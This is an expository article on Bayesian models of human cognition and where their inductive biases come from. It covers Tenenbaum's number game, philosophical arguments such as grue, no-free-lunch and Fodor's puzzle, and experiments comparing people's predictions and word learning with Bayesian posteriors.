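# Bayesian Models of Human Cognition and Where Their Inductive Biases Come From

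## What a Bayesian model of the mind contains, and what its builder supplies

Bayesian models of cognition treat human learning mathematically, as inference under uncertainty. A learner in these models begins with a set of possible explanations, some more plausible than others, and shifts belief among them as evidence comes in. Researchers have built such models for word learning, categorization, causal learning, speech perception, intuitive physics and how people work out one another's goals.

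Bayesian models of the mind address an old problem. In *How to Grow a Mind*, Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues (2011) ask how human minds "get so much from so little". A two-year-old who has heard the word "horse" applied to a few horses can use it more or less correctly for horses in general. But those examples also fit "all animals", "all horses except Clydesdales" and any number of stranger meanings. The child cannot tell which meaning is right from the examples alone, so she must also rely on something else.

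Inductive bias is whatever, other than the data, leads a learner to prefer one conclusion over another that fits the data equally well. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Two learners are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asked for another valid string. One offers "3,4 -> 5" because it took the string to be about counting, and the other offers "3,4 -> 3" because it reuses characters from the example. Both answers fit the evidence, so the difference between them comes entirely from the learners.

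### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule states how a learner should combine bias and data. Write h for a hypothesis, d for the observed data and H for the hypothesis space, the set of all hypotheses that the model is able to represent. Then:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′), where the sum runs over every h′ in H

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these data if the hypothesis is true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the data. The denominator only makes the posteriors add up to 1, so any increase in belief in one hypothesis must reduce belief in others.

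Tenenbaum and colleagues illustrate the rule with a man whose cough might be explained by a cold, lung disease or heartburn. The likelihood favors a cold and lung disease, since heartburn does not cause coughing. The prior favors a cold and heartburn, since lung disease is rare. Only the cold scores well on both. Because the rule multiplies the two terms, a very low score on one is hard to offset with a high score on the other.

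A learner usually wants to predict new observations more than to judge hypotheses. The posterior predictive gives the probability of a new observation by averaging its probability under every hypothesis, weighted by each hypothesis's posterior probability.

The view of probability as a degree of belief goes back to Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace in the 18th century, and psychologists began to test whether people follow Bayes' rule in the 1950s. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, early experimenters found people roughly Bayesian but "conservative", slower to change their minds than the rule prescribes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky then showed in 1972 that people often neglect base rates when judging probabilities, which amounts to neglecting the prior. The approach recovered when researchers turned from explicit probability judgments to other tasks. In 1987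 Roger Shepard used Bayes' rule to derive how far a property of one object should generalize to another. John Anderson extended the idea to memory and causal learning as "rational analysis", in which researchers derive the best solution to a problem the mind faces and then check whether people behave accordingly. *A Bayesian framework for concept learning*, Joshua Tenenbaum's 1999 doctoral thesis at MIT, applied Bayesian inference to concepts that people learn from a handful of examples. Tenenbaum, Thomas Griffiths and their collaborators did much of the later work, and Tenenbaum and Griffiths wrote the textbook *Bayesian Models of Cognition* (2024) with Nick Chater.

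David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis, and what a Bayesian model claims about the mind depends on its level. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that produce that solution or something close to it, and the implementation level describes the physical machinery. In Marr's example of bird flight, aerodynamics explains why wings generate lift, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how a bird actually flies. Most Bayesian models belong to the computational level. They can predict people's answers even if nobody applies Bayes' rule in their head, because a rough shortcut or a neural network could produce nearly the same answers. *Bayes in the Age of Intelligent Machines* argues that neural networks and Bayesian models complement each other because they lie at different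 levels.

### The number game

A number game illustrates all the parts of a Bayesian model. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a short computer program that accepts some numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. They saw one or more randomly chosen numbers that the program accepts, then rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 other numbers.

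After the single example 60, players gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 50 slightly ahead of 51. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they rated multiples of 10 near 1 and other numbers near 0. After 60, 52, 57 and 55, ratings were highest close to the examples and fell with distance. Logic alone doesn't determine these ratings, because there are 2^100 possible sets of numbers from 1 to 100, and one in 16 of them contains 60, 80, 10 and 30.

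In Tenenbaum's model each hypothesis is a set of numbers. The model assumes that the program's examples are independent random draws from the true set, every member being equally probable. If a set h has |h| members, the probability of n particular examples is therefore:

P(examples | h) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ if every example belongs to h, and 0 otherwise

Tenenbaum calls the consequence the size principle. Among the sets that contain all the examples, smaller ones get a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. The hypothesis "multiples of 10" contains ten numbers up to 100, so the likelihood of 60, 80, 10 and 30 under it is (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

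| Hypothesis | Members | Likelihood of 60, 80, 10, 30 | Relative to multiples of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly these four numbers | 4 | 1 in 256 | 39 times higher |
| Multiples of 10 except 20 and 50 | 8 | 1 in 4,096 | 2.4 times higher |
| Multiples of 10 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | the same |
| Multiples of 5 | 20 | 1 in 160,000 | 16 times lower |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | 625 times lower |

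The lower rows reflect the intuition that four random draws all ending in zero would be a surprising coincidence if the program accepted every even number.

A simple case shows how the likelihoods turn into predictions. Suppose a learner considers only multiples of 10, multiples of 5 and even numbers, and gives each a prior of one third. After the single example 60, the likelihoods are 1/10, 1/20 and 1/50, which give posteriors of about 59%, 29% and 12%. The posterior predictive probability that the program accepts another number is the sum of the posteriors of the sets that contain it. This is 29% for 55, which is only in the multiples of 5, 12% for 22, which is only in the even numbers, and 100% for 20, which is in all three sets. After all four examples, the posteriors are about 94%, 6% and 0.2%, and the same calculation gives nearly all-or-none predictions of 6% for 55, almost zero for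 22 and 100% for 20.

For 60, 52, 57 and 55, no simple mathematical set fits, but many intervals of similar size do: 52 to 60, 51 to 61, 50 to 60 and so on. None is much more probable than the others. When the model averages over them, the probability that a new number belongs to the set falls gradually with its distance from the examples, because fewer of the intervals include distant numbers.

"Exactly these four numbers", in the top row of the table, makes the examples about 39 times more likely than "multiples of 10" does. If the learner has this hypothesis as well as the original three, with equal priors on all four, it takes 97% of the posterior. The predicted probability that the program accepts 20 then falls from 100% to under 3%, although anyone who plays the game expects it to accept 20. More examples don't solve the problem, because the list grows with them. After nine different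 multiples of 10, each seen once, "exactly these nine" still has a likelihood 2.6 times higher than "multiples of 10". Only the prior can rule such a hypothesis out. It has to favor "multiples of 10" by more than 39 to 1 just to put that hypothesis ahead after four examples. Tenenbaum's model leaves the four-number list out of the hypothesis space altogether, which is the same as giving it a prior of zero.

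### What Tenenbaum wrote by hand

The largest item is the hypothesis space. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list 5,084 hypotheses: 24 mathematical properties, such as odd, square and prime numbers or the multiples and powers of small numbers; 5,050 intervals, one for each run of consecutive numbers between 1 and 100; and ten decades. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026), which refits the model to a larger set of human answers, also uses 5,084. Tenenbaum's published paper has 5,083, and *Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006), a summary of the thesis, has 5,090.

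Tenenbaum chose the model's hypotheses himself, but human data inspired them. Earlier researchers had collected people's judgments of how similar the digits 0 to 9 are and used a clustering method to extract the groups that best accounted for those judgments. They found groups with a shared mathematical property, such as 2, 4 and 8, and runs of consecutive numbers, such as 1 to 4. Running the method on all the numbers from 1 to 100 was impractical, so Tenenbaum built a larger space of the same two kinds of groups by analogy.

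The prior weights in the published model give half of the total probability to the mathematical hypotheses, which share it equally, and half to the intervals, with those about ten numbers long favored over very short or very long ones. Because there are far fewer mathematical hypotheses than intervals, each is initially roughly 150 times more probable than the average interval. This ratio is about 50 in the lecture slides and about 250 in Murphy's summary, where the mathematical share is two thirds and "chosen by hand". These differences hardly matter for 60, 80, 10 and 30, because any interval that contains all four has at least 71 members and therefore a tiny likelihood. They matter more after a single example, because it does little to separate the hypotheses.

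A researcher can use a general rule to generate the prior instead of coding it by hand, but must still choose the basic regularities the rule starts from and the ways of combining them. The slides sketch a rule that combines a few regularities with "and", "or" and "and not", and gives a lower prior to hypotheses that need more combinations. Under this rule, "multiples of 10 except 20 and 50" is possible but improbable.

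The likelihood also involves a choice. Murphy contrasts strong sampling, which assumes that examples are drawn at random from the concept, with weak sampling, in which numbers come from anywhere and the program only labels them. Under weak sampling, every hypothesis that fits the examples has the same likelihood. The three-hypothesis learner would then give 55 a probability of one third after four examples, the same as after one. "Multiples of 10" and "even numbers" both contain all four examples, and their likelihoods differ by a factor of 625 because the learner assumes strong sampling. The learner has to supply that assumption, so the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* seems too narrow here when it locates inductive bias in the prior, on the grounds that the data enter Bayes' rule only through the likelihood.

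Finally, the researcher decides how the model turns beliefs into answers. Tenenbaum's model averages over all hypotheses. Using only the single best hypothesis would remove the gradients. Lake and colleagues add a lapse rate, the share of answers that the model treats as random guesses.

Tenenbaum tested two of these choices by removing each in turn. The full model's predictions accounted for 91% of the variance in the average ratings. A version with weak sampling accounted for 74%; it did well after one example, but its predictions failed to sharpen after four. A version that kept the size principle but always answered from the smallest set containing the examples accounted for 47%, because it generalized far too narrowly from few examples. The test is modest, with eight players and two adjustable numbers in the prior, but it suggests that both the size principle and the averaging contribute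 to the model's fit. It provides much less evidence about the hypotheses themselves, because all three versions used the same hand-coded space.

The number game is not unusual in this respect. In *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues describe a similar model of how children learn words, then concede that "we have built in a great deal", including a restricted hypothesis space. The 2004 slides end their account of the number game with an open discussion question about where the hypothesis space and the prior come from.

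### Three tests for a replacement

The handwritten parts of a model can be replaced with something learned from data, such as a prior estimated from many related problems or a trained neural network. One test of the new model is how well it predicts human judgments, ideally for examples and people not used to fit it. A learned bias that predicts these judgments much less accurately than the hand-coded model does is a poor substitute, however natural its origin.

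A model can predict people's answers well without explaining how they acquired their biases. Lake and colleagues trained a neural network first to imitate Tenenbaum's model and then to match the answers of human players, and it predicted new answers better than Tenenbaum's model did. They say explicitly that this procedure does not reflect how people acquire their biases. Children do not start with a finished Bayesian model and then adjust it to fit other people's answers. An explanation would have to show how what infants plausibly have at birth, combined with the kind of experience children get, produces adults' preferences. The biases may be partly innate, in which case a model that learns everything from scratch could match adults perfectly and still be wrong about how their biases developed.

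The amount of data is a separate issue. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner experiences 10 million to 100 million words of language, while developers routinely train large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, on trillions of words or pieces of words, at least ten thousand times as much. A network could acquire humanlike preferences from that much text without showing that the amount a child receives would be enough. Griffiths and colleagues report that language models trained on amounts closer to the human range have less impressive linguistic abilities.

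## Theoretical arguments that every learner needs some built-in bias

Anything that replaces the handwritten parts of a Bayesian model will have its own inductive bias. Arguments from philosophy, computer science and statistics all lead to this conclusion, though people have sometimes used them to make much stronger claims about human nature.

### Goodman's "grue"

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that observations alone do not favor one prediction over another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, an object is grue if it is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t.

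Suppose gemologists examine thousands of emeralds before time t and find every one green. Every one is also grue, meaning green if examined before t and blue otherwise. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but the green hypothesis implies that the first emerald examined after t will be green, while the grue hypothesis implies that it will be blue. In Bayesian terms, the two hypotheses have the same likelihood, so the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors, whether the record lists ten emeralds or ten million.

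Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as defective just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for that speaker "green" is the word that mentions a time. Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. This describes a bias people have but does little to explain why the bias should lead to true predictions.

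### No free lunch

The computer scientist David Wolpert proved a more general result in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, state a simple version for yes/no labels. A learning algorithm sees the labels of some objects and predicts the labels of the rest. If we average its error on the remaining objects over every possible labeling of them, with equal weight on each, the result is exactly 1/2 for every algorithm, which is no better than guessing.

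Their example is a person who wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl. Each kind may be tasty or not, which allows 2^8 = 256 classifications. A learner with a flat prior gives each of them a probability of 1/256. Every label it sees rules out half of the classifications that remain:

| Labels seen | Classifications left | Of these, how many call the next bowl tasty |
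|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 128 |
| 3 | 32 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 |

After seven labels, two possible classifications remain, and they disagree about the eighth bowl. The learner gives that bowl a 50% chance of being tasty, the same as before it had tasted anything, even if all seven bowls were tasty.

The learner could instead start with a preference for simple rules. Eight of the 256 classifications are very simple: every bowl is tasty, no bowl is tasty, or a single feature decides (six rules, such as "hot bowls are tasty"). If these eight share half of the prior equally and the other 248 share the rest equally, each simple rule starts out 31 times as probable as each of the others. If the first seven labels fit "hot bowls are tasty", the two remaining classifications are that rule and the same rule with an exception for the eighth bowl. The learner then gives the label predicted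 by the rule a probability of 31/32, or about 97%. If the seven labels fit none of the simple rules, each possible label for the eighth bowl still has a probability of 50%.

The preference helps only if the simple rules are in fact more likely to be correct than other classifications. For each of the eight simple rules, one classification differs from it only on the eighth bowl, and if that classification is the true one, the learner is wrong with the same 97% confidence. Averaged over all 256 classifications with equal weight, the gains and losses cancel.

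Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving all possible situations equal weight amounts to assuming a world in which nobody can learn anything, so it is not surprising that all algorithms do equally badly there. They defend a weaker statement that needs no averaging: any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, also denies that the theorems are a reason to believe in equal weights, which he treats as a tool for proofs. He writes that what matters in practice is how well an algorithm is "aligned" with the problems it is used on.

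The two sides still disagree about what a learner can justify. Cross-validation is the standard practice of choosing the method that predicts best on data set aside from training. Wolpert argues that without some assumption about the world, there is no formal reason to prefer it to choosing the method that predicts worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that, given a set of candidate methods and independent samples from a stable source, cross-validation provably approaches the best of them as data accumulate, while the opposite practice approaches the worst. They make a similar point about Bayesian learning, which has no output until someone supplies a prior. On this view, needing a prior is not a defect particular to Bayesian models, because other learners also have a bias, even if nobody has written it down.

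### Fodor's puzzle

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used similar reasoning to argue that people cannot learn new concepts. *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005) contains the transcript of a symposium at which he restated the argument. In his view, learning a concept means forming and testing hypotheses about it. Stating a hypothesis already requires concepts, so a learner cannot use this method to acquire its basic concepts, those not composed of others. Fodor also held that most everyday concepts, notoriously including "carburetor", are basic in this sense, which would mean that people do not learn them.

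Many critics attacked the claim that most concepts are basic, and Fodor's later version of the argument doesn't rely on it. Someone who tests whether "bachelor" means "unmarried man" must already be able to think about unmarried men, and anyone who can do that has the concept of a bachelor. Fodor did not conclude that all concepts are innate, since a child might acquire some by a process other than learning, such as the imprinting by which some young animals attach themselves to a parent.

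Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, explain why the puzzle applies to Bayesian models. Inference shifts probability among existing hypotheses but never adds a new hypothesis. If P(h) = 0, the numerator of Bayes' rule is zero, so the posterior is zero whatever the data. For example, Tenenbaum's model of the number game has no hypothesis for "numbers whose digits add up to 7", so it could not learn that rule however many times it was given 7, 16, 25, 34 and 43 as examples.

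### Perfors's answer

Amy Perfors argued in the 2012 article *Bayesian Models of Cognition* that learning is possible even though a learner cannot add to its hypothesis space. Her argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of hypothesis space. The latent space contains everything the learner can represent. The explicit space contains only the hypotheses the learner is actually considering, and can therefore compare, test and use for predictions.

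Perfors compares the learner to an English typewriter with an endless supply of paper. The latent space is every document the machine could produce, which includes *The Tempest* but no Vermeer painting or poem in Russian script. The explicit space is the pile of pages typed so far, and people can read, edit or burn only the pages in that pile. Learning consists of typing new pages and deciding which are best, without changing the typewriter.

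Perfors concludes that it is incoherent to demand that a learner discover something outside its latent space. Suppose some outside process adds hypotheses to that space. If scientists can explain the process, it follows rules, and those rules determine in advance which hypotheses it could add. The original hypotheses and all the possible additions then form a larger latent space, which is just as built-in as the original. If the process follows no rules, hypotheses appear at random, and few people would call that learning.

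On this account Fodor's claim is "true but trivial". All concepts are innate in the sense that the brain can represent them, but they need not be innate in the more interesting sense of being available for thought. A learner makes a hypothesis explicit by manipulating the elements that define the hypothesis space, much as a typist presses keys, and these elements need not be concepts that anyone can think about or put into words. So the failure to define "carburetor" in simpler words doesn't show that children are born with the concept.

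The regress argument is convincing, but it holds largely by definition, because the latent space includes whatever a brain could come to represent after any possible experience. No observation of a child could show that space growing. The typewriter's space contains *The Tempest* along with a vast amount of gibberish, but random typing would not produce the play in the lifetime of the universe. A psychologist wants to know which hypotheses a learner reaches, in what order and after how much data. Perfors treats this search as a separate problem that Bayesian research had only begun to address.

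Rule and Piantadosi give a related reply to Fodor. They doubt that people can gain expressive power in principle, because human thought can probably already express any computation. But memory and time are limited, so a newly composed concept can greatly extend what a person can think in practice. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, goes further and argues that learning can create basic concepts that nobody could define in terms of earlier ones. Perfors's definition would put any such concepts in the latent space from the start. Part of this disagreement is therefore about whether the learner's original system includes only its concepts or everything in the brain that could give rise to concepts.

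### How much a learner starts with

Neural networks have a hypothesis space too. A network's architecture, meaning its units and the connections between them, determines which functions it can compute, and training changes only the strengths of those connections. The learning rule also influences which of those functions the network learns. Perfors argues that it therefore makes no sense to divide models into those with a built-in hypothesis space and those without one. More useful questions are how large the space is and how strongly the prior concentrates on a few hypotheses.

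For a finite space, the entropy of the prior can capture both in one number. Entropy, −Σ P(h) log₂ P(h), measures in bits how uncertain the learner is at the start. The flat prior over 256 oatmeal classifications has an entropy of 8 bits. A learner that considers only the eight simple rules, with equal probability, has 3 bits, so its designer has built in the other 5 bits. The prior that gives the simple rules half of the probability has about 6.5 bits, so only about 1.5 bits are built in, but they were enough to move the prediction for the eighth bowl from 50% to 97%.

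A learner that considers only eight classifications picked at random also has 5 bits built in, but they would rarely help it. By this measure, the flat prior has the least built in, yet a learner with that prior can never learn anything about a bowl it hasn't tasted. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, calls such a prior strongly biased because it amounts to certainty that the world is irregular. No prior is neutral, so the bits measure how far a learner's prior is from the flat one, which is itself a bias.

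It is hard even to count the distinct hypotheses a neural network has. The number of weights doesn't give the count, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. A flat prior over weights also doesn't give a flat prior over functions, because some functions correspond to many more settings than others. The learning rule, the length of training and the starting weights all affect which function the network learns, and researchers have tried in later experiments to separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the architecture. In practice, researchers often have to infer a network's bias from how it generalizes.

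### Bias, variance and the amount of data

If a small hypothesis space risks excluding the truth, why not give every learner an enormous one? Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, answers with a standard result from statistics. Let f(x) be the true value of a curve at x, and h(x) the value predicted by a learner that has seen one random sample of data. Writing E for the average over all the samples it might have seen:

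E[(f(x) − h(x))²] = (f(x) − E[h(x)])² + E[(h(x) − E[h(x)])²]

The left side is the learner's average squared error, excluding unpredictable noise. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which is large if the learner's average prediction is far from the true curve. The second is the variance, which is large if the predictions change a lot from one sample to another. Statistical bias depends on the true curve, whereas inductive bias is a property of the learner alone. For example, a learner that can only draw straight lines always has the same inductive bias, but its statistical bias is zero when the true curve is a straight line.

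Griffiths generated 100 samples of ten noisy points from a quadratic curve and fitted three kinds of function to each. Straight lines changed little between samples but missed the curve, so they had fairly low variance but high bias. Eighth-degree polynomials, which can bend up to seven times, came close to the true curve on average but varied greatly from sample to sample. Quadratics had low bias and low variance. When each sample had 100 points instead of ten, the eighth-degree polynomials varied hardly more than the quadratics, so a rich hypothesis space is a disadvantage mainly when data are scarce.

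A graded prior can avoid the dilemma. Griffiths keeps all the eighth-degree polynomials but makes large coefficients improbable, especially on the higher powers of x. The learner prefers smooth curves when it has little data, but with enough data it can still learn any polynomial in the space, whereas a learner restricted to straight lines can never learn a quadratic.

How fast data overcome a prior depends on how differently the hypotheses predict them:

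P(h₁ | d) / P(h₂ | d) = [P(d | h₁) / P(d | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

In the number game, each random example that is a multiple of 10 is twice as probable under "multiples of 10" as under "multiples of 5". A player who starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for "multiples of 5" will narrowly favor "multiples of 10" after ten such examples, because 2^10 is 1,024. More generally, Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that under weak conditions one can choose a prior so that the posterior converges on the truth, provided the truth is in the hypothesis space.

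A hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the data. Data also cannot distinguish between hypotheses that give the same probability to everything observed so far, such as green and grue before time t, or the two classifications that remain after seven bowls. A child who hears a new word three times may have too little evidence to overcome even a moderate prior.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

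In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to serve for any problem. Its hypothesis space contains everything that a computer program can generate. Choose a universal machine U, which is a computer that can run any program, and let a hypothesis h have the prior

P_U(h) = Σ 2^(−length of p), where the sum runs over all programs p that make U produce h

Program length is measured in bits, and each additional bit halves a program's contribution, so hypotheses with short programs get most of the probability. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that inductive learning can be proved to work, given a preference for simple theories and a general expectation of structure in the world. The preference and the expectation are both assumptions about the world, and the no-free-lunch theorems do not rule them out.

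The preference for simplicity also depends on the machine. A program written for another universal machine V will run on U if a translator precedes it. If the translator takes c bits, then P_U(h) is at least 2^(−c) × P_V(h) for every hypothesis. Since c is fixed, the choice of machine adds only a limited total prediction error, even over an endless series of observations. But people learn from short series, and with a translator of 100 bits the two priors can differ by a factor of about 10^30. Goodman's problem also arises here, because on a machine with a one-step instruction for "grue", the program for grue emeralds is shorter than the program for green ones. Solomonoff's prior is also impossible to compute exactly, so no actual learner could use it without further choices.

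### Nativist and empiricist readings

Colombo (2017) points out in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* that nativists and empiricists both accept some innate structure but disagree about its character. Empiricists expect a few general-purpose learning mechanisms, while nativists expect many mechanisms or bodies of knowledge that each serve one domain, such as grammar, faces or other people's minds.

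Nativists start from the fact that inference needs a set of hypotheses. Faculty of Language's *Nativism rationalism and empiricism* (2014) quotes Fodor's view that theories of learning explain only how experience fixes beliefs, which makes sense "only against the background of radical nativism". But a few elements can generate many hypotheses. Rule and Piantadosi describe a model of word learning that starts with a few elements such as "cause", "go" and "up", and combines them into "x causes y to go up", roughly the meaning of "lift". The same elements can be combined into endlessly many other meanings.

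Nativists have a better argument when data are scarce. If children must generalize from few or poor examples, variance is the main source of error, and they need strong biases that suit the problem. Griffiths connects this view with Noam Chomsky's work on language. He connects the opposite view, that weak general biases are enough, with research on neural networks. Which view is right depends on how much usable data children get in each domain, which is an empirical question.

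Empiricists can accept every argument above. The preference for rules with a single deciding feature made learning about oatmeal possible, but it would apply equally well to mushrooms or dogs. A prior for one problem may also come from experience with others, as in hierarchical models that learn a shared prior from several related problems. Griffiths warns against reading a prior as a list of innate constraints, because it may also reflect knowledge from other domains or the limits of working memory. The regress argument requires only that the learner start with some bias, which either evolution or a programmer could supply.

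Colombo's main test case is the assumption that light comes from above, which people use to tell bumps from dents by their shading. In a 1970 experiment, chicks raised in cages lit from below still behaved as if light came from above, which suggests an innate bias, at least in chickens. But human adults shifted their assumed light source toward the side after touching objects whose shape contradicted it. Colombo takes such findings as evidence that the human bias is not innate in the sense of being rigid. They are weaker evidence about where the bias came from, since experience can revise an innate expectation as easily as a learned one. Among children aged 4 to 12, the assumption gained influence only with age, which is consistent with learning but also with an innate tendency that matures late.

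## Experiments that compare people's judgments with a computed posterior

Every learner needs a prior. To find out which priors people have, and whether they combine them with data as Bayes' rule prescribes, researchers give volunteers a small problem and compare their answers with the computed Bayesian solution. This comparison tests all the parts of the model at once. If researchers can adjust the prior until the predictions match, a good fit is weak evidence for the model. The evidence is stronger if the prior comes from a source other than the answers being predicted.

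Five studies that Tenenbaum co-wrote took their priors from different sources. Some priors came from measurements of the world, such as the running times of real films. Others came from separate judgments, such as ratings of how similar two animals are. The researchers stipulated the rest, writing down what seemed reasonable and sometimes adjusting one or two parameters.

### Everyday predictions

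In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how much a film would take in all if it had taken $40 million so far, how long a man of a given age would live, and how long a poem was, given the number of one of its lines. Each student made one prediction on each of five topics, based on one of five possible starting values for that topic. For life spans, these values were the ages 18, 39, 61, 83 and 96.

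The model predicts an unknown total T from the amount so far, t. It assumes that t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and T, so the likelihood of t is 1/T if T is at least t, and 0 otherwise. This is another form of the size principle from the number game, because a long life contains more moments than a short one, so each moment is less probable. The posterior is proportional to p(T)/T for all totals of at least t. The model's prediction is the median of the posterior, so the true total is equally likely to be above or below it.

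The shape of the prior determines what kind of rule comes out. Film grosses roughly follow a power law, in which most films earn modest amounts and a few earn enormous ones. Writing ∝ for "is proportional to":

p(T) ∝ T^(−g)

Multiplying by the likelihood gives a posterior proportional to T^(−g−1). Integrating it from some value x upwards, and dividing by the same integral from t upwards, gives the probability that the total exceeds x:

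P(T > x | t) = (t / x)^g

This equals 1/2 when x = t × 2^(1/g), so the best prediction is a fixed multiple of the amount so far. For real film grosses the multiple is about 1.5, which corresponds to a g of about 1.7. A film that has earned $40 million so far should end up near $60 million, and one that has earned $6 million near $9 million.

The reigns of pharaohs and the careers of members of the US House of Representatives roughly follow an Erlang distribution, which rises to a peak and then falls off exponentially:

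p(T) ∝ T × e^(−T/β)

Here the factor T cancels the 1/T in the likelihood and leaves a pure exponential, so that

P(T > x | t) = e^(−(x − t)/β)

This equals 1/2 when x = t + β ln 2, or about t + 0.69β. The model's best prediction therefore adds the same number of years however long a pharaoh has already ruled.

Life spans are bell-shaped, with a mean of about 75 years and a standard deviation of about 16. No simple formula gives the median, but a computer can find it numerically. It is about 71 for a man of 18, about 85 for a man of 75, and about 101 for a man of 96. The prior almost entirely determines the prediction when t is small, so the prediction stays near the mean (slightly below it, because the likelihood is higher for shorter lives). When t is large, the prior keeps the prediction only a few years above t.

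| Shape of the prior | Examples | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | Film grosses, poem lengths | Multiply t by a constant |
| Erlang | House careers, pharaohs' reigns | Add a constant to t |
| Bell curve | Life spans, film running times | Near the mean at first, later slightly above t |

Applying the wrong rule gives absurd results. Multiplying current age by 1.5 would give a predicted life span of 15 years for a ten-year-old girl and 112 years for her 75-year-old grandfather.

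Griffiths and Tenenbaum measured most of the priors from public records, including the grosses of 5,302 films, the lengths of 1,000 poems, a full mortality table, the careers of 2,150 House members and the baking times in 619 cake recipes. They did not fit any parameters to the students' answers on these topics. The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the model's for life spans, film running times, film grosses, poem lengths and House careers. They were also close for cakes, whose baking times follow an irregular distribution that none of the three formulas describes. A single prior proportional to 1/T, which some statisticians recommend for quantities about which nothing is known, would have done badly. It is a power law with g = 1, so its prediction is always twice the observed value, which means predicting that a man of 96 will live to 192.

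The students were less accurate about the reigns of pharaohs. Their predictions had the right form but were too high. Griffiths and Tenenbaum then asked 35 other undergraduates how long a pharaoh typically reigned, and the median answer was 30 years. An Erlang prior with that median has a β of 17.9, whereas the records of 126 reigns give about 9.3. For a pharaoh already 11 years on the throne, the predicted total reign is about 17 years using the β from the records and about 23 using the β from the students' answers. The model matched the predictions closely when it used the β from the students' answers. Because this prior came from other people's judgments, the result supports the claim that people reason consistently from what they believe, but not that their beliefs are accurate.

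Researchers disagree about the true distribution of the time callers spend on hold, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum inferred a prior from the students' answers. They fitted all three kinds of prior, and a power law with g = 2.43 fit best. Under that prior, the predicted total wait is about a third longer than the time already spent waiting. The good fit here is not evidence for Bayesian inference, because the analysis assumes it.

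A ninth topic, the length of marriages, produced no usable result. Just over half of the students answered that the marriage would last forever, so the median was not a finite number.

The study is unusually strong because much of its prior came from outside the laboratory. Its likelihood did not, and the choice of likelihood affects the predictions. If a learner treated the film's current gross only as a lower limit on the total, without assuming it was observed at a random moment, the 1/T factor would disappear. With the same measured prior, the best prediction would then be about 2.7 times the current gross, or more than $100 million for the $40 million film. The students' answers favor the random-moment assumption, but only if their beliefs about films match the real distribution. Each point on the prediction curves is a median over roughly 25 to 40 students, and no student answered more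 than one question per topic. The group's answers can therefore match the curve even if no single student knew the whole distribution.

### Learning a word from one or three examples

In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) built their hypotheses from people's judgments of similarity, because the true distribution of word meanings can't be looked up the way film grosses can.

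They introduced 22 adults to a puppet, Mr. Frog, who spoke a foreign language. The adults saw photographs of one or three objects with a new name, such as "fep", and picked out the other feps from 24 test objects. The examples could be one Dalmatian, three Dalmatians, three different kinds of dog or three different kinds of animal, with matching sets of vegetables and vehicles. Three Dalmatians fit all the same meanings as one Dalmatian, but if the word had a broader meaning, such as "dog", seeing three Dalmatians would be a surprising coincidence, like the four multiples of 10 in the number game.

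Xu and Tenenbaum also tested two groups of 36 children aged three and four, using toys. In the second group, children who saw only one object heard it named three times, so that every child heard the word equally often. The table shows how often the adults and this second group of children extended the word, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles. The labels use the dogs as an example (the children saw terriers instead of Dalmatians).

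| Examples | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three kinds of dog | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

After one example, people are unsure how far a word extends. After three, they mostly settle on the narrowest natural category that covers all the examples. The children did the same, even though they heard the word three times whether they saw one object or three, so their judgments depended on the number of different objects rather than how often the word was paired with an object.

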